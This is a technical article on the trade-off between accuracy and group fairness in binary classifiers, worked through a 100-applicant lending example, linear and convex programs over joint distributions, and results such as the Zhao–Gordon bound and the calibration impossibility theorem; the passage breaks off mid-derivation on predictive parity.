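# Accuracy and group fairness as an optimisation over joint distributions with fixed marginals

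## What does it mean to optimise over joint distributions instead of over models?

A classifier is a rule that takes the facts on record about a person and returns one of two answers, such as "approve" or "refuse". Lenders use classifiers to decide loan applications, employers to pick candidates for interview, and courts to judge whether a defendant is likely to reoffend. Researchers in group fairness compare how classifiers treat different groups of people, and study how much accuracy a classifier has to give up to treat the groups alike. Most of them train models and measure the results. A smaller number work without training models, and compute from the statistics of the population which combinations of accuracy and fairness are possible for any classifier.

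A lending case shows why anyone would want that. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) compared several models on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe. With logistic regression, one of the simplest models in common use, a marginalised group's approval rate was only 0.67 times that of other applicants. Among applicants who would repay, the group's approval rate was 16.5 percentage points lower. The model had no access to group membership, but other facts about an applicant can reveal it. A neural network ranked applicants better but had a worse ratio, 0.58. A training method that penalises a model when its predictions reveal group membership raised the ratio to 0.84 and still ranked applicants better than the logistic regression did.

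The logistic regression's accuracy did not require its gap, since another model was more accurate and had a smaller gap. An experiment of this kind cannot show whether an untried model would do better still. *FACT* (Kim, Chen and Talwalkar, 2020) describes an engineer in this position, who tries one method after another to meet a regulator's fairness rule and may never learn that the data make the rule impossible to meet. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey that found nearly 400 methods for making classifiers fairer.

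### A hundred loan applicants

An invented population has 100 applicants in two groups. Each applicant's true label is positive if they would repay and negative if they would default.

| | Would repay | Would default | Total | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 8 | 32 | 40 | 20% |
| Group 1 | 30 | 30 | 60 | 50% |
| Everyone | 38 | 62 | 100 | 38% |

The base rate is the share of a group whose true label is positive. Now suppose a lender runs some classifier over all 100 people and approves everyone with a positive prediction. Crossing predictions with labels gives four kinds of outcome in each group:

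| | True positives (repay, approved) | False negatives (repay, refused) | False positives (default, approved) | True negatives (default, refused) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 28 |
| Group 1 | 27 | 3 | 6 | 24 |

The classifier is right about 6 + 28 + 27 + 24 = 85 of the 100 people, so its accuracy is 85%. The selection rate is the share of a group that receives a positive prediction, which is 10/40 = 25% in group 0 and 33/60 = 55% in group 1. The true positive rate is the same share among only those who would repay, 75% in group 0 and 90% in group 1. The false positive rate is the share among those who would default, 12.5% in group 0 and 20% in group 1. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, warns that work on loans often calls default the positive outcome, which swaps the meaning of false positives and false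 negatives.

### Four definitions of fairness

Let A be a person's group, Y the true label and Ŷ the prediction, where Y and Ŷ are 1 for positive and 0 for negative. P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) is the probability that a person in group 0 gets a positive prediction.

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires equal selection rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

The example classifier misses equal rates by 30 percentage points. A looser version requires only that the lower rate be at least 0.8 times the higher one, which some researchers connect to the "80 percent rule" in American discrimination law. The classifier's ratio is 0.45. Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, reported that the US Federal Trade Commission had joined other federal agencies in no longer enforcing disparate impact claims, which concern neutral-looking rules that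 have unequal effects.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raise two objections to demographic parity. A lender could choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, and still satisfy it as long as the percentages match. It also rules out the perfect classifier whenever base rates differ: approving exactly the people who will repay means approving 20% of group 0 and 50% of group 1. Hardt and his co-authors proposed equalized odds instead, which compares people with the same true label:

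P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 1), for y = 0 and for y = 1

In words, both groups have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. Equal opportunity keeps only the half about people who would repay:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1)

The perfect classifier always passes both. The example classifier fails equal opportunity by 15 points, and its false positive rates also differ, by 7.5 points. Critics of these definitions point out that when base rates differ, the most accurate classifier available will generally have different error rates in the two groups, so forcing the rates to be equal makes predictions worse for some group than they need to be. *Classification* replies that unequal error rates mean mistakes harm one group more, often a group that was already badly off.

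Predictive parity turns the condition around and starts from the prediction:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = 0) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = 1)

Among approved applicants, the same share should repay in each group. In the example, 6 out of 10 repay in group 0 (60%) and 27 out of 33 in group 1 (82%). Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, examined this criterion for scores that predict reoffending, where it means that people labelled "high risk" are equally likely to reoffend whichever group they belong to. She also cautions that fairness is a social and ethical concept, and that a classifier can pass any of these tests and still do unequal harm, depending on how people use it.

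### Every classifier reduces to one table

Dividing each of the eight outcome counts by 100 gives a joint distribution, which assigns a probability to every combination of group, label and prediction. For example, the probability that an applicant belongs to group 0, would repay and is approved is 0.06. The eight probabilities add up to 1. Summing over one of the variables gives a marginal distribution. Summing over the prediction, by adding approvals and refusals together, gives the distribution of group and label, with probabilities of 0.08, 0.32, 0.30 and 0.30.

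Those four sums are the fixed marginals. They are the same for every classifier because they describe the applicants, and the classifier only sorts them. Chouldechova makes the same point about base rates, which constrain the table even though the people building the classifier can't directly control them. Treating the marginals as fixed assumes that predictions do not change outcomes. This assumption fails when, for instance, a school predicts that a student will drop out and then steps in to help.

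Accuracy and the fairness gaps above can be computed from the table without knowing how the classifier works. A points system, a neural network and a loan officer who tosses coins each give every applicant a prediction, and counting the results fills in the same eight cells. Accuracy is the sum of the four correct cells, and each fairness gap is a difference between ratios of cells. Hardt and colleagues call such measures "oblivious" because they depend only on the joint distribution of label, group and prediction. Kim and colleagues call the table the fairness-confusion tensor and write a dozen published definitions of fairness in terms of its entries.

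The reduction loses information. Two classifiers that approve different individuals but produce the same counts become the same object, and a gap caused by a lender's spite looks the same as one caused by inequality elsewhere in society. But the reduction also makes the search far smaller. There are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to say yes or no to 100 people, or about 10³⁰. The table has eight cells, and the four fixed sums leave only four of them free, because once the true positives and false positives in each group are known, subtraction gives the rest. In whole numbers, group 0 can have 0 to 8 true positives and 0 to 32 false positives, and group 1 can have 0 to 30 of each. That makes 9 × 33 × 31 × 31 = 285,417 tables. Classifiers that decide partly at random give the fractional values between them.

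### The search as a linear or convex program

Write TP₀ and FP₀ for the numbers of true and false positives in group 0, and TP₁ and FP₁ for those in group 1. To find the best accuracy when selection rates may differ by at most ε, one solves this problem:

maximise TP₀ + (32 − FP₀) + TP₁ + (30 − FP₁)

subject to 0 ≤ TP₀ ≤ 8, 0 ≤ FP₀ ≤ 32, 0 ≤ TP₁ ≤ 30, 0 ≤ FP₁ ≤ 30

and −ε ≤ (TP₀ + FP₀)/40 − (TP₁ + FP₁)/60 ≤ ε

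The first line counts correct predictions, the second keeps the table consistent with the population, and the third limits the unfairness. This is called the marginals-only program because the only facts it uses about the applicants are the group-by-label totals. It is small enough to solve by hand.

The problem is a linear program because the quantity to maximise and all the limits are sums of the unknowns, each multiplied by a constant. The permitted tables form a solid with flat faces, and at least one of its corners attains the best value, so a solver can find that value without guessing. The problem stays linear for equal opportunity and equalized odds because the denominators in those rates (8, 32, 30 and 30) are fixed. Predictive parity makes it nonlinear because its denominators are the numbers of approved applicants, which change during the search. Kim and colleagues show that the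 condition becomes TP₁ × FP₀ = TP₀ × FP₁, which multiplies unknowns together.

Convex programs are a broader class that keeps most of this convenience. The permitted set may have curved sides, but any blend of two permitted tables is also permitted, and the error of the blend is never more than the same blend of the two errors. So if no small step improves a solver's answer, that answer is the best in the whole set. Hamman and Dutta (2023), in *Demystifying Local and Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning*, measure unfairness by the mutual information between group and prediction, the number of bits that one reveals about the other. They set an upper limit on this mutual information, search over all joint distributions with the required marginals, and prove that the problem is convex.

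A lender can blend two classifiers by tossing a fair coin for each applicant and using one classifier on heads and the other on tails. On average, this gives the table halfway between the two classifiers' tables. But averaging the weights of two good neural networks can give a bad one, and a search over weights can stop at a setting that is better than nearby ones but far from the best.

Solving the program for each value of ε traces out the frontier, a curve showing the best accuracy possible at each permitted level of unfairness. The curve never falls as ε grows, because every table with a gap under 5 points also has a gap under 10. Equivalently, *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) states that demanding more fairness can never improve performance. This holds for the best possible classifier, but not necessarily for the model a lender already has, as the Southern European data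 showed. For the linear gaps, the curve also never falls below a straight line between two of its points, since a lender could reach that line by choosing at random between the solutions at those two points.

Some papers define the frontier through dominance instead. In *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026), one classifier dominates another if it has a strictly lower error and a strictly smaller gap, and the frontier consists of the classifiers that no other classifier dominates. Read literally, this definition includes some poor classifiers. A classifier that refuses all 100 applicants has a selection-rate gap of zero, and no gap can be smaller, so it is on the frontier even if another classifier with zero gap is more accurate. Defining the frontier as the best accuracy at each permitted gap avoids this problem.

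### Upper bounds and achieved points

The program above searches too large a set. The set includes the table with no mistakes, although no lender knows for certain who will repay. Wang and colleagues point out that, while every classifier yields a table, some tables can't come from any classifier using the available features. In their extreme example, the features are unrelated to both group and label. Any classifier using them must approve the same share of all four kinds of applicant. In the population of 100, the most accurate choice is then to refuse everyone, which gives an accuracy of 62%.

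A search over too large a set is still useful if the set includes every table that a real classifier could produce. The best table in the set is then at least as accurate as the best reachable one, so its accuracy is an upper bound. A trained model gives a lower bound on the best reachable accuracy at its level of unfairness, because the model's own table is reachable.

The example classifier has an accuracy of 85% and a selection-rate gap of 30 points. The perfect table has the same gap (50% minus 20%) and an accuracy of 100%. So if a gap of 30 points is permitted, the best accuracy any classifier could achieve with this lender's features is somewhere from 85% to 100%. Better training can raise the lower figure, and removing tables that no classifier could produce from these features can lower the upper one. If the two figures meet, they give the best achievable accuracy exactly. *Fairness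 vs Performance* (2026) describes the resulting frontier as a fundamental limit that no decision system using the same features can beat.

The two bounds support different conclusions. If even the oversized set contains no table that meets a regulator's fairness rule at 90% accuracy, no model can do so, and the engineer can stop looking for one. If the set does contain such a table, a matching model may or may not exist. A trained model proves that its own combination of accuracy and fairness is possible, but repeated failures to improve on it don't prove that it has reached the limit. Both bounds refer to the whole population. A model tested on a few hundred people can score above its true accuracy by chance, and base rates estimated from a small sample can shift the upper bound.

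## What do the groups' label rates alone say about the cost of fairness?

When two groups have different base rates, every classifier that satisfies demographic parity makes some mistakes, and a short formula gives the minimum error. The base rates and group sizes alone set no minimum error for equal opportunity or equalized odds. Both results follow from the marginals-only program.

### The program in full

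With q(a, y, ŷ) for the probability that a person belongs to group a, has true label y and gets prediction ŷ, the program is:

minimise q(0,1,0) + q(0,0,1) + q(1,1,0) + q(1,0,1)

subject to q(a, y, ŷ) ≥ 0 for all eight unknowns

and q(a, y, 0) + q(a, y, 1) = P(A = a, Y = y) for each group and label

and a limit on unfairness

The first line is the error, which adds up the refused repayers and the approved defaulters in both groups. The right-hand sides of the equalities are the four fixed marginals. Without the fairness limit in the last line, the minimum error is always zero, because the program can approve exactly the people who will repay. Any error that appears when the limit is added therefore comes from the limit.

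### The fairness-confusion tensor

For calculation, Kim and colleagues write the fairness-confusion tensor, their name for the table of eight outcomes, as a single list, with FN and TN for false and true negatives and N for the number of people:

z = (TP₁, FN₁, FP₁, TN₁, TP₀, FN₀, FP₀, TN₀) / N

The example classifier with 85% accuracy has z = (0.27, 0.03, 0.06, 0.24, 0.06, 0.02, 0.04, 0.28).

Each requirement then becomes a row of eight coefficients. Multiplying each coefficient by the matching entry of z and adding the products gives one number. The row (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) gives the share of applicants who are repayers in group 1, which must equal 0.30, and three similar rows fix the other marginals. The row c = (0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0) gives the error, which is 0.15 for the example classifier.

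Demographic parity requires (TP₁ + FP₁)/N₁ to equal (TP₀ + FP₀)/N₀, where N₀ and N₁ are the group sizes. Clearing the denominators turns this into one row, whose product with z must be zero:

(N₀, 0, N₀, 0, −N₁, 0, −N₁, 0) / N = (0.4, 0, 0.4, 0, −0.6, 0, −0.6, 0)

Equalized odds takes two rows, one for true positive rates and one for false positive rates. With M₀ and M₁ for the numbers of positives, they are:

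(M₀, 0, 0, 0, −M₁, 0, 0, 0) / N = (0.08, 0, 0, 0, −0.30, 0, 0, 0)

(0, 0, N₀ − M₀, 0, 0, 0, −(N₁ − M₁), 0) / N = (0, 0, 0.32, 0, 0, 0, −0.30, 0)

The upper row alone is equal opportunity.

A row's value is zero exactly when the rates are equal. Otherwise it is the gap between the rates multiplied by the population shares of the two sets of people being compared, because the denominators were cleared. The example classifier has a selection-rate gap of 0.30, so the demographic parity row gives 0.30 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.072. Its true positive rates differ by 15 percentage points and its false positive rates by 7.5, but the corresponding row values are 0.0036 and 0.0072. The true positive value is smaller because the population has few repayers in group 0. Anyone who sets a tolerance on these values should first convert it back into percentage points.

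Kim and colleagues' general problem searches the valid tensors for the one that minimises

Σ μᵢ fᵢ(z) + Σ λⱼ φⱼ(z)

Each f is a performance loss that runs from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), each φ measures one kind of unfairness, and the weights μ and λ determine how much each one counts. Most of their analysis uses a simpler case, the least-squares version:

minimise (c·z)² + λ‖Az‖²

Here A stacks the rows of the chosen fairness definitions, and ‖Az‖² is the sum of their squared values. Setting λ to zero ignores fairness, and raising it penalises unfairness more heavily. The problem is convex, and ordinary solvers from a Python library can handle it. Kim and colleagues also solve it with a hard limit, ‖Az‖² ≤ ε, instead of the penalty. Because the values are scaled and squared, a 10-point gap in selection rates among the 100 applicants corresponds to a limit of only about 0.0006. They call this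 approach model-agnostic because it uses no trained model. A model-specific version restricts the search to what an existing classifier's predictions allow.

### Solving demographic parity by hand

Demographic parity doesn't need a solver. Take one group with selection rate s and base rate p. True positives count towards both rates, so the difference between the rates comes entirely from mistakes: s − p is the number of false positives minus the number of false negatives, divided by the size of the group. The group's error rate is the sum of the same two numbers, divided by the same size. A sum of two non-negative numbers is never smaller than their difference, so

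error rate of the group ≥ |s − p|

The two sides are equal when all the group's mistakes are of one kind. Weighting each group by its share w of the population gives

total error ≥ w₀|s₀ − p₀| + w₁|s₁ − p₁|

The base rates are 30 points apart. If the selection rates may differ by at most ε, they have to move away from the base rates by at least 0.30 − ε between them. Each point of movement costs 0.4 mistakes per 100 applicants in group 0 and 0.6 in group 1, so the cheapest plan makes the whole adjustment in the smaller group:

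least error = min(w₀, w₁) × max(0, |p₁ − p₀| − ε)

The lowest possible error rate is 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.12 at exact parity and 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.08 at ε = 0.1. The best accuracy rises linearly from 88% at exact parity to 100% at an allowed gap of 30 points, and stays at 100% for larger gaps.

The table for exact parity shows who the 12 people are:

| | Repay, approved | Repay, refused | Default, approved | Default, refused | Selection rate |
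|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 8 | 0 | 12 | 20 | 50% |
| Group 1 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 50% |

All 12 mistakes are loans to defaulters in group 0. The lender can choose any 12 of the group's 32 defaulters, and with a tolerance of 10 points it needs only 8. The "80 percent rule" happens to require 8 mistakes here too, because group 0's selection rate has to reach 0.8 × 50% = 40%.

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, proved the formula before the tensor was introduced, by counting mistakes. Approving one more defaulter in group 0 narrows the gap by 1/40, or 2.5 points. Refusing one more repayer in group 1 narrows it by 1/60, or about 1.7 points. Narrowing the gap by 30 points therefore takes 12 such approvals or 18 such refusals. They also showed that an optimal solution contains no other kind of mistake, because refusing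 repayers in group 0 or approving defaulters in group 1 would widen the gap and lower the accuracy.

So group sizes alone determine whether the most accurate way to reach parity increases or decreases the number of loans. In *On the relation between accuracy and fairness in binary classification*, Žliobaitė (2015) describes the rule for an imaginary "oracle" that knows every true label. The oracle raises the disadvantaged group's acceptance rate if the favoured group is larger, and otherwise lowers the favoured group's rate. Among the 100 applicants, the number of loans rises from 38 to 50.

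A lender with money for only 38 loans can't do that and has to pair each extra approval in group 0 with an extra refusal in group 1. Each pair narrows the gap by about 4.2 points and adds two mistakes, so parity takes 7.2 pairs on average, or 14.4 mistakes. Kamiran and Calders give the general formula for this case, in which 2w₀w₁ replaces the smaller group's share.

The result also depends on the choice of accuracy as the objective, because accuracy counts an approved defaulter and a refused repayer as equally bad. If an approved defaulter instead costs the lender twice as much as a refused repayer, approving 12 defaulters costs as much as refusing 24 repayers, and the cheapest way to reach parity is to refuse 18 repayers in group 1. This moves the burden to different people in a different group, even though the base rates and the fairness rule are the same.

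The solutions to Kim and colleagues' least-squares version lie on the same straight line. Substituting the line into their objective gives a gap of 0.30/(1 + 0.36λ) for the 100 applicants. With λ = 1, the gap is 22 points and the error is 3.2%. With λ = 10, the gap is 6.5 points and the error is 9.4%. No finite λ gives exact parity. Without the squares, the solution would jump from the full gap to no gap at a single value of λ.

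With more than two groups, exact parity requires one selection rate s for every group, and the least error is the minimum over s of Σ wₐ|pₐ − s|. *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing* (Xian, Yin and Zhao, 2022) generalises this expression to more than two labels. For yes-or-no labels, the best s is a weighted median of the base rates, meaning that at most half the population is in groups with lower base rates and at most half is in groups with higher ones. If 50 more applicants form a third group with a base rate of 30%, the best common rate is 30%. The lender then approves 4 defaulters in group 0 and refuses 12 repayers in group 1, which makes 16 mistakes among 150 people.

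### The Zhao–Gordon bound

A better-known result looks at the groups' error rates separately. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, studied methods that transform people's features until the groups look alike, so that any classifier using the transformed features will select from both groups at the same rate. They proved that under demographic parity

error rate of group 0 + error rate of group 1 ≥ |p₁ − p₀|

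and that if the selection rates differ, one subtracts their gap from the right-hand side. The proof uses the same inequality as the hand solution. Each group's error rate is at least the distance from its base rate to its selection rate. Under parity the two selection rates coincide, so the two distances together must span the space between the base rates. The argument never mentions the features or the training method, so it covers every classifier.

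For the 100 applicants the two error rates must add up to at least 30%, which means that at least one group has an error rate of 15% or more. Many solutions reach the minimum:

| Common selection rate | Error rate, group 0 | Error rate, group 1 | Mistakes among 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 30% | 18 |
| 35% | 15% | 15% | 15 |
| 38% | 18% | 12% | 14.4 |
| 50% | 30% | 0% | 12 |

The sum is 30% in every row, while the number of mistakes ranges from 12 to 18. Zhao and Gordon point out that their bound ignores group sizes, which they consider a merit because total error can look small even when a minority has a high error rate. If group 0 made up 1% of the applicants and its base rate stayed the same, the least total error at parity would be 0.3%, but in that solution 30% of group 0 would still get the wrong decision. Multiplying the Zhao–Gordon bound by the smaller group's share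 gives the formula for total error.

Zhao and Gordon (2019) used an extreme case, in which group and label coincide, to show that classifiers can attain the bound. The journal version, Zhao and Gordon (2022), also titled *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, constructs an optimal fair classifier from the best unconstrained classifiers, assuming these are known. It also uses a linear program to compute the bound for more than two groups.

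The 2019 paper includes an experiment on predicting whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year, using Adult, a widely used dataset of personal details from the 1994 US census. Men make up 67.3% of the dataset, and the base rate is 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women. Zhao and Gordon trained a neural network alongside a second network that predicted each person's sex from the first one's internal features, and they penalised the first network when those predictions were accurate. The table compares their results with the minimum values that the two formulas give at each network's selection-rate gap.

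| Penalty weight | Selection-rate gap | Total error | Least total error | Sum of group errors | Least sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9 points | 15.7% | 0.3% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| 1 | 11.3 points | 16.2% | 2.7% | 28.6% | 8.4% |
| 5 | 3.2 points | 16.6% | 5.4% | 29.5% | 16.5% |
| 50 | 2.8 points | 20.1% | 5.5% | 36.0% | 16.9% |

Zhao and Gordon describe the results as consistent with their theory. They had to be, since the bound is a theorem, and the networks' errors are so far above it that it explains little of what happened. The error in the last row is clearly higher than necessary. Predicting a low income for a random eighth of people, and using the network with penalty weight 5 for the rest, would reach the same gap of 2.8 points with an error of about 17.6%.

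### Total error and added error

The formula does not necessarily give the number of percentage points of accuracy a lender would lose by switching from its most accurate classifier to a fair one, though Kim and colleagues encourage something like that reading. They recommend reading the model-agnostic frontier relative to the Bayes error, the lowest error possible with the available features, so that zero error on the frontier represents the accuracy of the best unconstrained classifier. For Adult, they put the Bayes error at around 12%, based on models other researchers had tested.

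That reading can be badly wrong. Suppose the lender knows nothing about the 100 applicants except their group. Its best option in group 0 is to refuse everyone, which makes 8 mistakes, and in group 1 it makes 30 mistakes whatever it does, so the Bayes error is 38%. Refusing all 100 applicants has the same error and satisfies parity exactly, so parity does not increase the lender's error. Adding the formula's 12% to the Bayes error would give 50%.

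Xian and colleagues show that when the problem is noiseless, meaning that the features determine every label, the least error under parity equals the error that parity adds. Otherwise the added error can be smaller than the formula's value, as it is for the lender who knows only the group, or it can be larger. It is larger, for example, when two groups both have a base rate of 40% but the features reveal every label in the first group and nothing about the labels in the second. The most accurate classifier then approves 40% of the first group and nobody in the second, so parity adds error even though the formula gives zero.

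The formula gives a minimum for total error, not the increase over a lender's current error. The Adult results fit this. Between the network with no penalty and the one with a penalty weight of 5, the formula's minimum rises by 5.1 points, while the actual error rises by 0.9. Adding the formula's 5.4% to a Bayes error of 12% gives 17.4%, which is more than the second network's error of 16.6%. The 12% is a rough estimate, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the worked example, but it supports the same conclusion.

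### Why equal opportunity and equalized odds appear to be free

If equalized odds replaces demographic parity in the marginals-only program, the minimum error is zero at every tolerance, because the perfect table always satisfies equalized odds. In the matrix form, the row for true positive rates gives 0.08 × 0.30 − 0.30 × 0.08 = 0, and the row for false positive rates gives zero because there are no false positives. The minimum error is also zero under equal opportunity, for the same reason, and under predictive parity, since everyone approved in the perfect table will repay.

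When only the groups' label rates are fixed, a fairness requirement can lower the maximum accuracy only if perfect prediction violates it. Perfect prediction violates demographic parity whenever base rates differ between groups. It satisfies equalized odds, so equalized odds can lower the maximum accuracy only when combined with another requirement that perfect prediction violates.

Wang and colleagues found a nearly flat frontier on real datasets. When they ran their algorithm with only the marginals fixed, the best accuracy was very close to 1 at every equalized-odds tolerance. Kim and colleagues plot model-agnostic and model-specific frontiers for equalized odds on Adult, and conclude that accuracy starts to fall only at fairness gaps below 0.01. The marginals-only program can't produce that drop, because the table for perfect predictions has no fairness gap, so the drop presumably appears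 on the model-specific frontier.

A flat frontier means that base rates and group sizes are too little information to show how much equalized odds would reduce accuracy. A real lender can't produce the perfect table, so it may still lose accuracy by meeting the constraint.

Knowing each group's selection rate as well changes this. Sabato and Yom-Tov (2020), in *Bounding the Fairness and Accuracy of Classifiers from Population Statistics*, considered an auditor who can't query a classifier and has no individual records, but knows each group's base rate and selection rate. They showed that these rates put a lower bound on a measure that combines inaccuracy and unfairness. The example classifier selects 25% of group 0 and 55% of group 1. Each selection rate is 5 points away from that group's base rate, so the auditor can work out that the classifier makes at least 5 mistakes per 100 people (it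 actually makes 15).

The auditor can also prove that the classifier violates equalized odds. If both groups had the same true positive rate t and false positive rate f, their selection rates would be 0.2t + 0.8f and 0.5t + 0.5f. The difference, 0.3(t − f), equals the observed 0.30 only if t = 1 and f = 0. But a classifier with those rates makes no mistakes and selects 20% of one group and 50% of the other, which doesn't match the observed selection rates.

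## Which fairness definitions can hold together, and what accuracy is left?

Demographic parity alone forces at least 12 mistakes among the 100 applicants, while equalized odds alone forces none. Requiring both forces at least 38, because the only classifiers that satisfy both make decisions that don't depend on whether an applicant will repay. Other combinations allow higher accuracy, and a few have no solution.

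### Demographic parity with equalized odds

Equalized odds gives both groups the same true positive rate t and the same false positive rate f. As in the auditor's calculation, their selection rates then differ by the base-rate gap times t − f, so adding demographic parity requires

(p₁ − p₀)(t − f) = 0

If the base rates differ, t must equal f, so the lender approves repayers and defaulters at the same rate. Among the 100 applicants, it refuses 38(1 − t) repayers and approves 62t defaulters, for a total of 38 + 24t mistakes. The lender makes the fewest mistakes, 38, by refusing everyone.

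Kim and colleagues treat such questions as systems of linear equations. They combine the equations for the chosen fairness definitions with those for the fixed marginals, and call the definitions incompatible if no table without negative entries satisfies every equation. Here, eight unknowns, four marginal equations and three fairness equations leave one free number, t. Demographic parity and equalized odds are therefore compatible, although every solution amounts to approving people at random.

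Half of equalized odds is much cheaper:

| Requirement | Fewest mistakes among 100 | How the lender gets there |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 12 | Approves 12 defaulters in group 0 |
| Demographic parity and equal true positive rates | 12 | The same |
| Demographic parity and equal false positive rates | 18 | Refuses 18 repayers in group 1 |
| Demographic parity and equalized odds | 38 | Refuses everyone |

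A tolerance also helps. If equalized odds holds exactly and the selection rates may differ by up to ε, the least error is 0.38 × (1 − ε/0.30). With a 10-point gap that is 25.3%, compared with 8% for demographic parity alone. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove a bound that allows a tolerance on both definitions. In each group,

|true positive rate − false positive rate| ≤ (ε + ρ) / |p₁ − p₀|

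where ρ is the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates. If both tolerances are 5 points, a lender serving the 100 applicants can approve repayers at a rate at most 33 points above the rate for defaulters.

*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) gives a mortgage example with 2,000 young applicants, of whom 10% repay on time, and 6,000 experienced workers, of whom 33% do. A classifier that selects 30% of repayers and 30% of defaulters in each group satisfies both statistical parity and equalized odds. It classifies 59% of applicants correctly, while refusing everyone would be correct for 72.5%. Another classifier selects 30% of each group, including 70% of each group's repayers, and classifies 81% of applicants correctly. It satisfies statistical parity but not equalized odds, because its false positive rate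 is 10% for experienced workers and 26% for young applicants.

Dutch investigators check for discrimination by comparing a group's share of the people selected with its share of the population. Bargh and colleagues, at the Dutch justice ministry's research centre, prove that this check is the same as demographic parity and recommend examining the base rates before relying on it.

Kim and colleagues plotted frontiers for sets of definitions on Adult and two synthetic datasets. Once they required demographic parity and equalized odds, adding some other definitions, such as equal average scores among people with positive labels, did not lower the best accuracy. A classifier that ignores both group and label also satisfies these added definitions. For incompatible sets, the frontiers stopped before the permitted unfairness reached zero. On the synthetic dataset with nearly equal base rates, the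 conflict appeared only when the permitted unfairness was very small. Likewise, in the formula above, error appears only when ε is smaller than the difference in base rates.

Their paper also reports an accuracy loss of over 60 percent under the two definitions on the synthetic datasets. The true loss can't be that large, because predicting the more common label for everyone satisfies both definitions and is right at least half the time. The figure must come from the computation or the way they reported it.

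### Calibrated scores

Many lenders and courts use scores instead of yes-or-no predictions. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. It found that Black defendants who did not reoffend had been labelled high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not reoffend. Northpointe, the developer, replied that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate.

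*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) showed why both sides could be right. Calibration within groups means that, in each group, a fraction v of the people with score v have positive labels. When base rates differ between groups, a calibrated score cannot also have the same average in every group for people with positive labels and the same average in every group for people with negative labels, unless it predicts perfectly.

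Kim and colleagues derive this result, for scores with only two values, from their linear system. Let the values be v₀ and v₁, with v₀ smaller, and let the lender approve everyone who has the higher score. Calibration adds four equations to the four marginals:

TPₐ = v₁(TPₐ + FPₐ) and FNₐ = v₀(FNₐ + TNₐ), for each group a

Eight equations in eight unknowns leave one table. In a group of N people with base rate p, the number approved must be

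N(p − v₀)/(v₁ − v₀)

and a share v₁ of them would repay. The theorem says that this table is the only solution, and that it exists only if both base rates lie between v₀ and v₁.

Suppose the scores are 0.1 and 0.7. The entries are averages, so they need not be whole numbers:

| | Repay, approved | Default, approved | Repay, refused | Default, refused | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
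| Group 0 | 4.67 | 2 | 3.33 | 30 | 58% | 6% |
| Group 1 | 28 | 12 | 2 | 18 | 93% | 40% |

Any calibrated score with these two values, whatever features or model produced it, gives repayers a 58% chance of approval in group 0 and a 93% chance in group 1. The average score among repayers is 0.45 in group 0 and 0.66 in group 1, and among defaulters it is 0.14 in group 0 and 0.34 in group 1.

Substituting this table into the other fairness rows shows what each would require:

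- Demographic parity needs equal base rates. The selection-rate gap is always (p₁ − p₀)/(v₁ − v₀), here 50 points, which is wider than the 30-point gap in base rates.
- Equal true positive rates need equal base rates or v₀ = 0, so that nobody with the low score would repay.
- Equal false positive rates need equal base rates or v₁ = 1, so that everybody with the high score would repay.
- Equalized odds, or equal average scores in both classes, needs equal base rates or both v₀ = 0 and v₁ = 1, which is perfect prediction.

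The last condition is the theorem of Kleinberg and his co-authors. Calibration makes the repaying share of approved applicants equal to v₁ in both groups. In the table, this share is 70% for both (4.67 out of 6.67 and 28 out of 40). Calibration therefore guarantees predictive parity, and another of the paper's corollaries, that the two hold together only under extra conditions, is wrong.

Smola and Smola give a short proof for scores with any number of values. A calibrated score's average in a group equals the group's base rate. Suppose that its average is m₁ among positives and m₀ among negatives, and that both are the same in the two groups. Then each base rate satisfies

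p = p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀

Subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives p₁ − p₀ = (p₁ − p₀)(m₁ − m₀), so m₁ − m₀ = 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so every positive must have score 1 and every negative score 0.

Researchers often state these conflicts in terms of independence, separation and sufficiency. For a score, independence means the same distribution in both groups, and separation means the same distribution among people with the same label. Sufficiency means that people with the same score have the same chance of a positive label in both groups, even if the score isn't equal to that chance. When base rates differ, Smola and Smola show the following:

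| Pair | What remains possible |
|---|---|
| Independence and separation | Only scores unrelated to the label |
| Separation and sufficiency | Only scores that reveal the label perfectly |
| Independence and sufficiency | Nothing |

### Predictive parity

Predictive parity is weaker than sufficiency because it compares only the approved applicants. Write π for precision, the share of approved applicants who would repay. Counting true and false positives in a group gives

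f = t × p/(1 − p) × (1 − π)/π

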